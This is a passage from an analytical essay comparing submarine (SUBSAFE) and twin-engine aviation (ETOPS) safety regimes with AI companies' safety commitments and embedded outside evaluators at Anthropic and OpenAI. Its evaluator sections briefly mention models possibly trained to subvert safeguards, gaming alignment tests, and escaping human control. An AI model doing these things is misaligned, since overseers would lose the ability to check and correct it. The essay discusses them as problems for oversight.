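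SUBSAFE did slip within about twenty years. A review that began in 1984 and grew after several equipment failures found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff had begun to see the standards as goals instead of firm requirements, which is how erosion starts. The Navy noticed because it checked, and in 1985 it set up an independent office to continue the checks. The episode is better evidence for SUBSAFE than an unbroken record would be, because it shows people catching the problem before they lost a submarine.

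Success has continued to make the safety commitment hard to maintain. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies disasters, told KALW that it is hard to keep people believing in an accident they have never seen. Every year the Navy makes staff watch a film about the Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

Signed records can also be false. According to the US Department of Justice, the head of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma faked strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of submarine steel between 1985 and 2017. She told investigators she thought one of the required tests, at −100°F (−73°C), was stupid. Auditors missed the fraud for three decades, until a colleague who was due to take over her job discovered it. None of the submarines sank, perhaps because the Navy's designs leave a good safety margin.

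The Navy also had advantages that a company lacks. It competed with the Soviet fleet, but it had no customers to lose to a rival if it kept a submarine in port for another month. Many of the people who design and oversee the submarines also go to sea in them for trials, so they share the risk.

### Two engines over the ocean

Airlines are a harder test because they compete fiercely and because their safety measure was openly meant only to allow wider use. From 1953, American regulators required twin-engined airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine, so that if one engine stopped, the crew could land before the other did. The rule kept twins off many ocean routes. By the early 1980s jet engines had become far more reliable, and Boeing and Airbus wanted to sell twins for those routes because they burned less fuel than planes with three or four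 engines. J. Lynn Helms, who ran the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reportedly told Boeing that it would be a cold day in hell before he allowed it.

In 1985 the FAA relaxed its rule and began to allow approved airlines to fly twin-engine aircraft up to 120 minutes from an airport. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 and later went further. These rules are called ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operational performance standards. An aircraft qualifies for a longer limit only if its engines rarely stop in flight. For 180 minutes, the benchmark is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across the world's fleet.

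If failures are independent, the chance of losing both engines follows from that figure. Each engine has a 0.00002 chance of stopping in any hour. On a ten-hour flight with two engines, the chance that one of them stops is about 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or 4 in 10,000. The chance that the other stops while the crew divert, which can take up to three hours, is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4 in 100 million. With a million such flights a year, that would mean one double failure about every 42 years.

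The same calculation for other limits, using the benchmark that applies to each, shows what happened as the FAA let twins fly further from land:

| Furthest distance from an airport | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on a ten-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 in 100 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 in 100 million |

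The standard tightened faster than the permission widened, so the accepted risk fell. It is also low compared with the risk under the original rule. If a 1950s piston engine stopped once in 5,000 hours, which would probably have been a good rate for the time, a ten-hour flight under the 60-minute limit would have had an 80 in 100 million chance of losing both engines. A modern twin three hours from land would then carry about a thirtieth of the risk that regulators accepted in 1953. The revision is justified and passes the test that the ferry company's ten small increases failed.

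The weak point is the assumption of independence. In 1983 mechanics left the O-rings off the same part of all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three lost their oil, and the crew got back to Miami only because they restarted one. If one shutdown in 1,000 comes with a second from the same cause, the chance of losing both engines on the ten-hour flight rises to about 40 in 100 million, and independent failures account for little of it. ETOPS rules therefore restrict airlines from having one mechanic do the same job on both engines. The rules can't remove every shared cause. In 2001 an Air Transat twin developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. Its crew didn't recognise the leak and pumped fuel from the good side into the leaking one, and both engines stopped. The aircraft glided for about 19 minutes to the Azores, and all 306 people survived.

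Regulators have also shortened the limit. In April 2018 the FAA cut it from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines. Compressor blades in those engines could crack after a long period at high thrust, which the remaining engine must sustain if the other stops. Airlines had to reroute flights or use other aircraft, at considerable expense.

Some of the credit belongs to the FAA, since neither Boeing nor the airlines could grant themselves a longer limit. But the FAA had also approved Boeing's 737 MAX, which had its first crash six months after that decision. A better explanation for the difference is that engine shutdowns are common enough to count. At the 180-minute benchmark rate, a fleet flying five million engine-hours a year has about 100 shutdowns, so a bad engine shows up in the figures long before anyone dies. The software that caused the MAX crashes had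 no comparable record of failures to check when the FAA approved it.

Rivals also helped. Airbus was selling the four-engined A340 for long routes, and Virgin Atlantic painted "4 engines 4 longhaul" on its A340s. Pilots' unions argued about each extension. The pressure to relax the rules was still strong, but many people stood to gain from finding fault with them.

### Odysseus and the crew

Both programmes take the decision away from the person who most wants to go ahead. The social theorist Jon Elster analysed such arrangements in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He wrote that people bind themselves when they do something now to make themselves more likely to act a certain way later, and that the binding must work through something outside their own minds. A resolution is not enough, because the person who made it can abandon it. Odysseus relied on his crew, who had wax in their ears and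 orders to tie him tighter if he begged to be released.

If a company can revise its own promise, nobody else can hold it to that promise, though the embarrassment of breaking it still gives it some force. Suppose Larch has promised to pause if its safeguards fall behind, and rewriting the promise would cost it $50 million in lost trust and departing staff. Larch will pause if pausing would cost $10 million, but it will rewrite the promise if pausing would cost $500 million. The promise therefore holds only for short, cheap pauses, although people outside the company most need it to hold for long ones. When Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance, Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. On this account, a company will keep such a commitment only when keeping it would cost less than the scrutiny would.

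Making promises impossible to revise would be a mistake. The Navy changed its submarine safety criterion 37 times in the first 11 years, and a rule frozen in 1963 would by now be useless or dangerous. Odysseus also knew where the Sirens were and how long it would take to sail past them, whereas an AI developer writing a policy in 2023 didn't know what pressures it would face or how long they would last. The important thing is who has to agree to a change. Larch could promise that no revision will take effect for six months, or that an outside body must approve any that weakens a safeguard. It could still revise its policy as it learned, but it could no longer lower the pass mark in the week before a release.

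Elster later came to doubt that the idea applied to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he accepted that people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others. It is fair to suspect a leading AI company of the same when it calls for industry-wide rules, though the rules might still be good.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, comparing them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

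Anthropic began with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

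OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November, are much narrower. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people inside the company for four months to examine four agreed claims, including one about whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their safeguards. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering.

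According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees the company had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

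Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of checking whether the company follows its own commitments, which is the most serious gap for anyone worried about erosion.

| | SUBSAFE's technical authority | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose it | The Navy | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What it can examine | Designs, work records and requests for waivers | Most of what the company's risk assessors see | Evidence on four agreed claims |
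| Can it stop deployment? | Yes | No | No |
| What it can publish | It reports within the Navy | Its findings, with narrow redactions | Its findings, with redactions and limits on what staff say |
| How long it lasts | Permanent | Continuing, while Anthropic allows it | Four months |

The evaluators therefore supply information but have no authority. That information is still useful, and METR has shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access. In November it published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

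That review was separate from the embedded arrangement and had weaker terms, since Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. In the companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details could show other companies how to go faster. That danger is real, but the redactions also mean that readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions, much as they previously had to take Anthropic's, so the credibility of those conclusions depends heavily on how independent METR is.

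METR takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies give it access and free use of their models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its need for good relations with companies affected the design of the exercise and gave it a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central, though it stood by its conclusions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff are too few and too close socially to Anthropic's to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority they have.

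Gyges is right about authority, but he wrote before the November reviews, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that METR can't act as a check at all. A published disagreement makes it more expensive for a company to weaken its commitments. If Larch knows that an on-site evaluator will report any attempt to lower the pass mark, the cost of rewriting its promise might rise from $50 million to $200 million, and pausing would more often be cheaper than rewriting.

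More fundamentally, evaluators have little to measure against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. An aviation regulator can look up an engine's shutdown rate, whereas METR has to weigh evidence that even its own staff and Anthropic's researchers find ambiguous, and Anthropic then redacts part of it.

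Amodei has since proposed that the law require embedded evaluators. This would stop a company from dismissing them after an unwelcome report. The proposal would come closer to SUBSAFE only if the law also let someone other than the company decide what happens after such a report.

### Failures are easier to find

The best-documented cases are nearly all disasters, because nobody appoints a commission to investigate a safe shuttle landing. Suppose that 1,000 organisations adopt a safety measure to permit deployment and that 200 of them let it erode. If 10% of those 200 have a disaster and 1% of the other 800 do, there will be 20 disasters after erosion and eight without it. Researchers who study the 28 disasters will find erosion in 71% of them, although it happened in only 20% of the organisations.

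So the disasters can show how commitments erode, but not how often. In this example, erosion still makes disaster ten times more likely. Looking only at disasters also misses the other 180 organisations, where the limit moved but no disaster followed. The cracked blades in the shuttle's engines were a similar case, known only because Feynman examined the engines after Challenger's seals failed.

Zhu's study of AI safety frameworks avoids much of this problem because its companies were not chosen for their failures, but it covers a single young industry.

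Cases where the commitment held have the opposite bias. The Columbia board chose SUBSAFE because of its good record, and it would not have noticed a less successful programme with the same three offices. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no stake in the schedule. Rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This comparison is better evidence than a single success because it counts failures in both groups, but the groups also flew different rockets for different customers, so the checks may not account for the whole difference.

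The best remedy is to follow one organisation over time, or to follow everyone who receives a particular permission. ETOPS comes close to the second approach, because regulators approve each airline and track engine shutdowns whether or not an aircraft is in danger. No one yet keeps a comparable record of what happened after each AI developer loosened or tightened a safeguard.

The table below compares the main cases with the four premises. The premises came from several of these cases, so those cases can't independently confirm them. SUBSAFE and ETOPS are a fairer test, but they are only two programmes.

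| Case | Does the measure permit the activity? | Do those who gain judge it? | Is its purpose hard to measure? | Is there more pressure to loosen? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod safety case | Barely, since the aircraft already flew | Yes | Yes | Yes, from cost cuts | Decoupling |
| Challenger's seals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Erosion, though the measures' share in it is uncertain |
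| Air strikes in Afghanistan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until 2009 | Probably erosion, later largely reversed |
| Assured destruction | No, it limited purchases | No | Yes | Yes | Decoupling, but the limit mostly held |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abandonment under competition |
| Anthropic's release of Fable 5 | Yes | Yes, with outside testing | Partly | Yes | Held on its own terms |
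| Anthropic's limits on military use | Yes | Yes | No, the contract terms are clear | Yes | Held |
| SUBSAFE | Yes | No | Partly | Less than in most companies | Held, after a lapse in the 1980s |
| ETOPS | Yes | No | No | Yes, but rivals and pilots pushed back | Justified revision |
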